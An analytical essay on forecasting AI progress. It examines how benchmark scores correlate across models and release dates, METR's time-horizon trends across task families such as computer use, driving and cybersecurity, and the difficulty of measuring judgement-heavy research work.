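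The 3.69 comes from METR's own measurements, so this calculation isn't independent evidence of how fast horizons grow. The doubling time of 4.1 months applies only if the past relation between capability and horizons continues. A company that focused on long software tasks could lengthen its models' horizons without raising their general capability as much.

The formula is also of little use for ranking the current leaders. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so their predicted horizons differ by a factor of 2.1 at most. If horizons in the sample typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, an $R^2$ of 0.85 leaves a typical error of a factor of 2.4, which is larger than the predicted gap between any two of the ten.

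*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* states that METR's tasks were not an input to the ECI at its launch, so the high $R^2$ doesn't simply come from counting the same scores twice. But capability and time horizons both rise with release date, which alone can produce a high correlation.

### Models released years apart

Suppose that mathematics and coding scores each rise by 20 points a year. Models released on the same day typically differ from the average by 5 points on each test, and being good at one has no connection with being good at the other. If companies release models evenly over $T$ years, the correlation between the two scores is

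$$\frac{(20T)^2/12}{(20T)^2/12 + 5^2}$$

The correlation between mathematics and coding scores is 0.92 over three years but only 0.08 over three months. A forecaster with the three-year table would conclude that mathematics scores predict coding scores very well, yet mathematics scores would be almost useless for predicting which of two current models is better at coding.

Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which helps explain why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks. METR's results span from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and a benchmark with such a short history may rank some models in a different order than other benchmarks do.

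Krakauer estimated how much of the correlation comes from time. He collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, with GSM8K at the low end and GPQA Diamond at the high end. When he removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%.

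All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The weakest, 0.47, was between GSM8K's school mathematics and GPQA Diamond's science questions, and the strongest, 0.90, was between GSM8K and HumanEval's short programming problems. So, at least on these tests, some models are better at nearly everything than others of the same date. In the three-year example, where the abilities are connected only through time, the correlation would have fallen to zero.

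Model size can also produce a common factor. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually do worse on every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. It proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the dominant factor disappeared under this statistical model, which predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

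If Kearns is right, a forecaster can still expect a larger model to do better on a new task. But the general factor will be less helpful for comparing models of similar size, and companies often don't publish the size of their leading models.

### Signs of more than one ability

The second component may reflect abilities that the first does not. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the scores behind the ECI accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive. The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks of agentic work, such as operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five lowest are OpenAI models, including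 GPT-5.

Claudiness is only borderline significant compared with the components of random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores with averages from similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than it is. But Ho and colleagues found a related pattern without filling in missing scores. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their general capability, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified.

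Epoch AI uses these results to contrast two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so anything that raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything. This is like the earlier example of companies that train each new model on more code and more ledgers. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds.

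Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence, although developers might spend this way even if the training carried over well to other tasks. In the contingent world, trends could continue in many task families at once, but only while companies keep paying for progress in each.

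A version of the index with four abilities instead of one includes people as test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single ability score cannot rank people and models correctly on both tests. The four abilities correspond roughly to solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering older question sets. This version predicts held-out scores much better than the one-ability index.

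The four abilities are not firmly established, however. Only 6% of the table has scores, and repeated fits found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on previous ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently. The fourth ability is especially uncertain for current models, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

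A common factor may also weaken as developers adopt different methods. Krakauer grouped the models by period and calculated the share of variance in scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) that the first component explained in each period.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
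| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline after March 2024 to specialisation, including the arrival of reasoning models. The last period is the most relevant to a change of method, but it has only four models, which he acknowledges is too few for a significance test on four benchmarks. The two middle periods have seven or eight models each, so their shares could also differ by chance. Once most new models score near the top of a benchmark, small errors in the scores can hide a real correlation with other benchmarks.

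After removing the first component, Krakauer found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between skills, but removing the component would by itself produce an average of about $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$. The component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on others. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K at 0.53 with HumanEval, which suggests narrower abilities in addition to the general one.

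### Selective scores and shared targets

Correlations also depend on which scores people publish. A company may report only the tests on which its new model does well. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index. It reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

Developers also train for the same well-known benchmarks. A model can score well because its training data included the questions, which researchers call contamination, or because its developer trained it on very similar ones. This would strengthen correlations between popular benchmarks without improving performance on work that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly available models train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that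 contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

Even honest scores may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Combining many benchmarks is usually said to cancel some of the errors in individual ones, but it doesn't cancel errors from a fault that the benchmarks share, such as having only short questions with answers that a program can check.

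The ECI requires several scores per model, which makes capability look more general because it excludes specialised systems that can do only one kind of task. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any person at the board game Go but could do nothing else, and a table of scores from such systems would have no strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also finds a single factor, and concludes from it that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

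Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, and because researchers are more likely to notice a new benchmark if the best models do badly on it. Likewise, a strong correlation among mathematics, science and coding benchmarks is only indirect evidence of how well models will do at bookkeeping, unless someone has tested several models on bookkeeping too.

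### Predicting agents and chain of thought

Ruan and colleagues came closest to testing whether scores on some tasks predict performance on very different ones. They took 77 openly available pretrained models from 21 families, calculated the first three components of their scores on standard benchmarks, and used these components to predict scores on other tasks. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. In simplified form, the method has two equations:

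$$S_m = \theta_f \log F_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y_m) = \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

Here $S_m$ is the list of model $m$'s three component scores, $F_m$ is its training compute, and $Y_m$ is its accuracy on the new task. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns accuracy into the logarithm of the odds of success. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families $f$, because some families get more ability from the same compute. But $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend only on the task, so two models with the same component scores should do equally well on it, even if they belong to different families.

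In most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 models with the least training compute and predicted the scores of the other 30. On four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting the equations only to even smaller models and leaving GSM8K out of the components.

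They then tried two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, which require a model to act over many rounds. They left out the best 10% of models and predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. The predictions were accurate, and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had a large weight in both. This is direct evidence that coding scores help predict agentic performance. However, the only models left out were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

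The most relevant test for changes of method involves chain of thought, where a model writes out its steps before answering. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores for direct answers, for answers with written steps, and for answers combined from five attempts. All three curves predicted stronger models' scores quite well. The gain from writing steps grew faster with ability than the gain from combining attempts, and it was larger for models that were good at general knowledge and code. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict how a new method will perform in stronger models, but they need results from weaker models that use it.

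Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models in September, because choosing a formula after seeing the results can make it look better than it is. The curves for the emergent tasks also predicted the new models' performance accurately, including that of Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than most of the models in the fit. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared later that month, so the check doesn't cover reasoning models. Ruan and colleagues say they have not tested heavier use of inference compute.

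Later studies use related methods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on past data. The most accurate method predicted the first component from release date, then the benchmark score from that component. The study forecast that agents with a simple scaffold would score 55% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, or 85% if developers got much more out of their models. The general component alone therefore doesn't determine performance on agentic tasks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) applies observational scaling laws to simulating people's social behaviour. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for statistical models that allow several correlated abilities and differences between language model families.

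Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test that spans the arrival of reasoning models, but they predicted scores from pretraining compute instead of from other benchmarks. The limits they predicted held for most benchmarks but failed for hard mathematics. Predictions from component scores might have been more accurate, because a reasoning model's higher mathematics scores would also raise its component scores.

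But reasoning models could also have combinations of scores that earlier models never had. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the second and third components together accounted for only about 17% of the variation, so older models provide relatively little information on how much these components matter for a new task. If reasoning training raises mathematics by 40 points and leaves recall unchanged, the second component may move far outside its old range. Any error in its weight would then greatly affect the forecast. Training on different tasks has already produced such a combination in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which beat the Guru model at mathematics but solved almost no zebra puzzles.

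Researchers could test how serious this problem is by fitting the components and their weights only to models released before o1, then predicting later reasoning models' scores on agentic or knowledge-heavy tasks. Neither Ruan et al. nor Zhang et al. ran this test.

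## Trends over time in different kinds of task

To compare how fast AI is improving in different task families, researchers need several years of results for each family on a common scale. METR attempted this in July 2025 with nine existing benchmarks, using the time horizon as the scale. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some way of estimating how long the tasks take people.

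### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Where METR could get results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted a horizon and a slope for each model. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because doubling the length of a task would then raise the odds of failure by less than 28%. Where a benchmark published only an overall score $s$, METR used its assumed slope of 0.6 to find the horizon $h$ that would produce that score:

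$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(0.6\,\log_2 (h/t_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $t_i$ is the human time for task $i$, and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 1/4 with four choices. Suppose a model passes 36% of tasks that each take a person two minutes and can't be passed by guessing. Its log-odds of success are −0.58. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task time, it would have even odds on tasks about half as long, so its horizon is about one minute. On METR's own software suite, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the original horizons and was never off by a factor of two.

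The human times were often rough estimates. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions from MATH, and for LiveCodeBench he used the times that similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. An error that multiplies all of a benchmark's times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error in the ratio between long and short tasks does. Kwa assumed that hard LiveCodeBench problems take five times as long as easy ones. The ratio would have to be about 40 for success to fall with task length as gradually as it does on METR's own suite, and LiveCodeBench horizons would then double more than twice as fast. METR considers a ratio that large unlikely.

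The comparison included two benchmarks of computer use. In OSWorld, agents do short tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. In WebArena, they do tasks on websites.

| Task family | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Mathematics contests (MATH, Mock AIME) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (Mock AIME about 3) |
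| Science questions and programming contests (GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the families above |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Roughly similar to software, in a preliminary version | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME, CG-Bench) | No meaningful horizon | None |

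In 2025, the software trend predicted the rate of improvement in computer use fairly well but the level of performance very poorly. It predicted the rate of improvement in driving poorly. Over two years, a doubling time of 4 months multiplies a time horizon by 64, while a doubling time of 20 months multiplies it by 2.3. METR found no task family in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

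These rates are approximate. The preliminary version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, reported that Tesla's horizon grew sixfold in three years and that the horizon for mathematics contests grew fiftyfold in one. These figures imply doubling times of about 14 and 2 months, while the finished comparison, a short time later, gave 20 and 3 months.

### Human time as a common scale

METR could not give the video benchmarks a meaningful horizon because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. One possible reason was that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the segments a viewer needs to answer each one. The success rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the confidence interval ran from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise,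 so there may be no relationship.

Video length may be a poor estimate of how long people need to answer a question about the video. A reader of *Cross-domain time horizon* objected that people can skip to the relevant part, and Kwa agreed. Kwa had looked at a question about a 30-to-60-minute video, and it seemed to take about three minutes to answer with a searchable transcript. Real human times might predict difficulty better, but METR couldn't find any for these benchmarks. METR recommends reporting plain scores when a stand-in for human time, such as video length or the price of a freelance job, fails.

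The time humans take to complete a task better predicts its difficulty for AI on METR's own software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks based on which of 26 AI systems had solved each one. Human time predicted this difficulty well overall, although difficulty rose little among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's curve may therefore track general ability on the suite more closely than it tracks the length of task that a system can do. If the human times were revised, the curve would still rise steadily, but the doubling time, which is based on them, would change.

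The pattern might not hold for tasks that take longer than a day, and other kinds of work might need a different scale. Nguyen and Fithian think human time may not be the best measure for robotics. A person can pick up a wet glass in a second, but the same task can be difficult for a robot. For RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, METR had to assume that human time equals the length of the demonstrations supplied with the tasks.

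For office work, the success rate may be more informative than a horizon. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that most progress looked like a "rising tide", with gradual improvement across many tasks at once. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. If the log-odds of success on tasks of about an hour and a half keep rising as fast as they did between mid-2024 and late 2025, success will reach about 92% at the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues' forecast for most text-based tasks is 88% to 97%, which includes that figure. They count work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient, but many jobs require better.

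Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reverse METR's procedure. They use models' results to estimate how long tasks take people, so that a new benchmark needs no human study. They combined pass-or-fail results on METR's tasks with results from SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity contests). An item response model gave each task a difficulty $b$. METR's timed tasks then supplied the conversion to human time $t$:

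$$\log t = m\,b + k$$

The constants $m$ and $k$ come from a straight-line fit with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues checked the conversion on two benchmarks with human times. On Cybench, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the time the first contestants took to solve the task, though the $R^2$ was only 0.45. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates increased with the four time ranges that human annotators had given. The estimates were more accurate on both benchmarks than direct estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months.

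This validation of METR's trend is only partly independent, though Liu and colleagues call it independent, because METR's tasks supply the conversion to human time. Both checks also use software or cybersecurity tasks, the subjects of METR's own suite. The method could badly overestimate human times in a family of tasks where AI lags. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a software horizon of about an hour, as Epoch AI noted, yet it passed only about 36% of OSWorld's tasks, whose median human time is two minutes. Since the model failed most of them, the conversion would put a typical OSWorld task at more than an hour. BRIDGE therefore can't detect that one family is behind another, because the lag would appear as longer human times.

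### Computer use since the comparison

If METR was right about computer use, the time horizon for those tasks should have kept doubling every few months while staying far below the horizon for software tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results since July 2025, when OSWorld's creators corrected most of the tasks. The table lists four Anthropic models that worked through the screen, had no separate way to run code, and were limited to 100 steps per task. The horizon estimates use METR's assumed slope of 0.6 and treat every task as taking two minutes, the median.

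| Model | Date of result | OSWorld score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% | 1.3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | 3.7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | 16 minutes |

The implied horizon for computer use doubled about every three and a half months, keeping up with the predicted rate, but it remained much shorter than the horizon for software tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure software horizons above 16 hours, though even 16 hours is about 60 times longer than 16 minutes.

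Scaffolds had a large effect on the implied horizon but much less on how fast it grew. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% in a scaffold called Agent S2.5, a fivefold increase in the implied horizon. A year later, the best score with any scaffold was 90.2%, so the implied horizon had again doubled every three and a half months or a little longer.

The measured rate becomes unreliable when models score near the top of the benchmark. Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks and judged about 10% invalid because of serious errors. If no model can pass those, Fable 5 passed about 96% of the valid tasks, and its implied horizon rises from 16 minutes to over an hour. The same correction barely changes Sonnet 4's horizon, so the doubling time falls to about two months. The benchmark's creators have also changed another 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 update, and about 10%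 of tasks depend on live websites, so part of any trend may come from tasks getting easier or harder.

OSWorld scores partly reflect skill at writing code, as well as skill with a mouse. According to Epoch AI, agents can do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. Models with tools for running code score considerably higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes installed spreadsheet-editing packages even though nobody had given it such tools. Progress in programming may therefore have raised OSWorld scores directly, by letting models use code instead of clicking. This is a form of transfer, but it wouldn't extend to programs that an agent can operate only through the screen.

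Companies also train models specifically for computer use. Holo3, one such model, scored 80.4% in April 2026, above the 72.1% Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a month earlier. So computer use, the lagging family of tasks, may have kept pace partly because developers invested in it directly, which a forecaster couldn't have inferred from the software trend.

### A longer computer-use benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by OSWorld's creators at XLANG Lab and their collaborators, introduces 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal, find the amounts in messy receipts, trace the orders through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older benchmark but completed 20.6% of these tasks.

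The horizon model would predict a drop of about this size. Assuming a slope of 0.6 and treating every task as having its benchmark's median length, the two scores imply horizons of 13 and 20 minutes for the same AI model. A slope of 0.53 would fit both scores exactly. The agreement is surprisingly good, given that the median task on the new benchmark is 48 times longer. But two scores are too few to confirm the horizon model, and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides length. For example, the new tasks more often span several applications, and the agent sometimes needs to ask a simulated user for missing information.

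*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress "transfers only partially from horizon-based scaling laws." Tasks that people find easy often remain hard for agents, and completion falls close to zero on the longest workflows.

The reasons agents fail also seem to have changed. In a sample of 550 failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved clicks in the wrong place. On the new tasks, agents usually control the screen well but forget instructions, miss new messages, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. In 2025, the post *Cross-domain time horizon* suggested that models were bad at acting coherently, which fits the later failures, while a reader blamed poor vision and mouse control, which fits the earlier ones. More accurate clicking could have driven much of the earlier trend without helping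 with the problems that now limit agents.

How the benchmark counts success makes an even larger difference. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI reports binary accuracy, which counts a task as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, weighted by importance. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, and treating that as a success rate would imply a horizon of two hours instead of 20 minutes.

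Results since then mix scoring rules, tasks and methods:

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Difference from the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August 2026 version with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular's own agent system; Simular helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | A subset that works offline, with simulated delays |

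The last three are companies' own figures, collected by Steel.dev, a leaderboard site. Measured by full completion, the horizon would have more than tripled, from 20 minutes for Opus 4.8 to 65 minutes for Fable 5.1, but nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the modified tasks and grading. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with OSWorld pass rates would be even less reliable, and Steel.dev warns against it on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. It is safer to compare models within one setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in the same simulation as Astra and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40.

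Outside developers add further variation. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent run shell commands as well as click, whereas the main official baselines typically only operate the screen. It also uses Qwen3.7-Plus both as the agent and in the grader. Model-based judgement contributes only about 12% of the total score on this benchmark, which limits how much this overlap can affect the result.

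### Driving and cybersecurity

METR couldn't use its usual method for driving, so it relied on the average time between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. If the chance of a disengagement is the same in every minute, the 50% horizon is

$$h = \ln 2 \times (\text{average time between disengagements})$$

A car that goes 100 minutes between disengagements on average has a horizon of 69 minutes. METR took distances from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that collects reports from drivers and tracking apps, and converted them to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make the estimated horizon too long. If they use newer versions on harder roads, the reported trend would also be too flat.

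The 20-month doubling time for self-driving comes from Tesla, which may be the wrong company to follow. A trend in what AI can do should use the best system available, and METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead. Waymo doesn't publish the figures that METR would need. *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions claims of one disengagement every 17,000 miles, which at 30 miles an hour would be a horizon of nearly 400 hours, but METR doesn't trust these claims without a precise definition. We therefore can't infer from Tesla's trend how fast the best driving systems improve.

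The slow rate also makes the Tesla trend hard to test. With a doubling time of 20 months, the horizon should have grown only 1.7-fold between July 2025 and October 2026, and a modest change in who reports their trips could hide an increase that small or create a false one. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have grown 13-fold over the same period.

Cybersecurity is much closer to software, and METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps its own series of time horizons on cyber tasks. It first estimated a doubling time of eight months, then one of 4.7 months, and later models exceeded both trends. Over two years, the first estimate implies an eightfold increase and the second a 34-fold one. Both this series and METR's show fast progress, but a forecaster who had relied on the first estimate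 would have badly underestimated the later models, even on the same kind of task. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from which models each fit includes.

### The families that have benchmarks

All these comparisons cover only task families that someone has built a test for. METR says benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It writes that even without contamination, benchmarks "still represent an easier-for-models distribution of tasks." METR also finds it plausible that researchers pick subjects where they expect progress within months of publication. A sample chosen that way would contain mostly fast trends, even if AI were improving slowly at most kinds of work.

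A benchmark has no measurable trend if every model fails on it or every model succeeds. Liu and colleagues had to leave out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because they couldn't estimate the difficulty of those tasks from the results. The hardest tasks are therefore the most likely to be missing from a trend.

METR notes that its benchmarks hardly cover the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Only one of its task families, computer use, had short time horizons, so METR couldn't say whether such families usually catch up or stagnate. Computer use has since kept pace, but it has obvious commercial value, its tasks can be scored automatically, and several companies are training models for it. Its progress is therefore weak evidence about skills that lack those advantages.

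METR expects the date of automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires, so the skills it still lacks could matter most. AI would make up a 50-fold shortfall in just under two years with a doubling time of four months, but would take more than nine years at the slower Tesla rate.

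## Research work and tasks that need judgement

Most AI benchmarks use work that a program can check, but a lot of paid work can't be checked that way. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and depend on other people. The goal may be unclear or change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A researcher who chooses a new direction may wait a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and may never learn what the alternatives would have produced.

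### Messier tasks in METR's suite

METR looked for signs of this problem in its original 2025 data. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a typical benchmark task, such as having to coordinate with others or use a limited resource efficiently. Each task got one point for every factor that applied to it. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

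Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But in this data, models did not clearly improve more slowly on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect on horizons could be. A fall in success from 50% to 42% lowers the log-odds by 0.32, so with METR's usual slope $\beta$ of 0.8 to 1, each point of messiness shortens the horizon by a factor of

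$$e^{0.32/\beta} \approx 1.4 \text{ to } 1.5$$

A research task with a messiness score of 12 is 8.8 points above the average task in METR's suite. If every point had the same effect, the time horizon for such research would be 17 to 35 times shorter than the published one. If that effect also stayed the same as models improved, the horizon would still double just as often. Both assumptions go beyond the data, because the suite had no tasks that messy.

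In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that no model in METR's original analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. It is a fair warning about how far the 2025 models were from doing real engineering work. But a low success rate doesn't show that progress is slow, and this one doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of task length.

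### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring can also miss faults in work that it counts as successful. A summary of METR's research, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions.

Let $p$ be the share of changes that pass the tests and $m$ the share of those that a maintainer would accept, so the share of usable changes is $mp$. If $m$ stays at 0.5 while $p$ doubles from 40% to 80%, the usable share also doubles, from 20% to 40%. But while $m$ is 0.5, the usable share can never rise above 50%, so usable code would have no 80% time horizon, however long the horizon for passing tests became.

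If $m$ also rises, the usable share could rise faster than the benchmark score. In the same example, if $m$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the usable share would triple, from 20% to 60%. A forecaster can't estimate $m$ from test results, and one overall rejection rate doesn't show whether $m$ is changing. The rejection rate also overstates how much work is wasted, because a rejected change may need only a small revision.

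### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tests judgement more directly. Its title ends with a warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet the same account reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

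The ratings suggest that models have become better at designing evaluations, but they don't give a growth rate. Nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" equals one doubling of the software horizon or five. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

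Such trends are hard to measure partly because human judges disagree. Suppose that experts decide whether an argument is sound, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will then agree on 68% of arguments, and so will an expert and a model that is equally accurate. A model that makes half as many mistakes will agree with an expert on 74% of arguments, and a perfect model on only 80%. Halving the error rate therefore raises the measured score by 6 points, and researchers would need more than 400 judgements per model to distinguish that gain from chance.

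A programming test with a reliable answer key would show the whole improvement, from 80% to 90%. Measured progress on judgement could therefore look slower than progress on software even if the underlying abilities were improving equally fast. METR's separate study of Anthropic's research has a related limitation. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's caveat that the capability index behind the study uses easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

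### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how their agents do on work that employees need. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several of these groups. But in the group of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones.

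These records also over-represent work that is easy to check, because OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. So even data from a real research organisation contain relatively little about choosing what to study, the kind of work that is hardest to evaluate.

OpenAI updated its figures in November and gave monthly success rates for two groups of tasks that agents completed on their own. The rough time horizon estimates below come from a logistic curve through each month's two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each group, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its task length.

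| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The two rates differ because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve flatter. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend the curve down to tasks of about 15 minutes, while the shortest tasks in the calculation take two hours.

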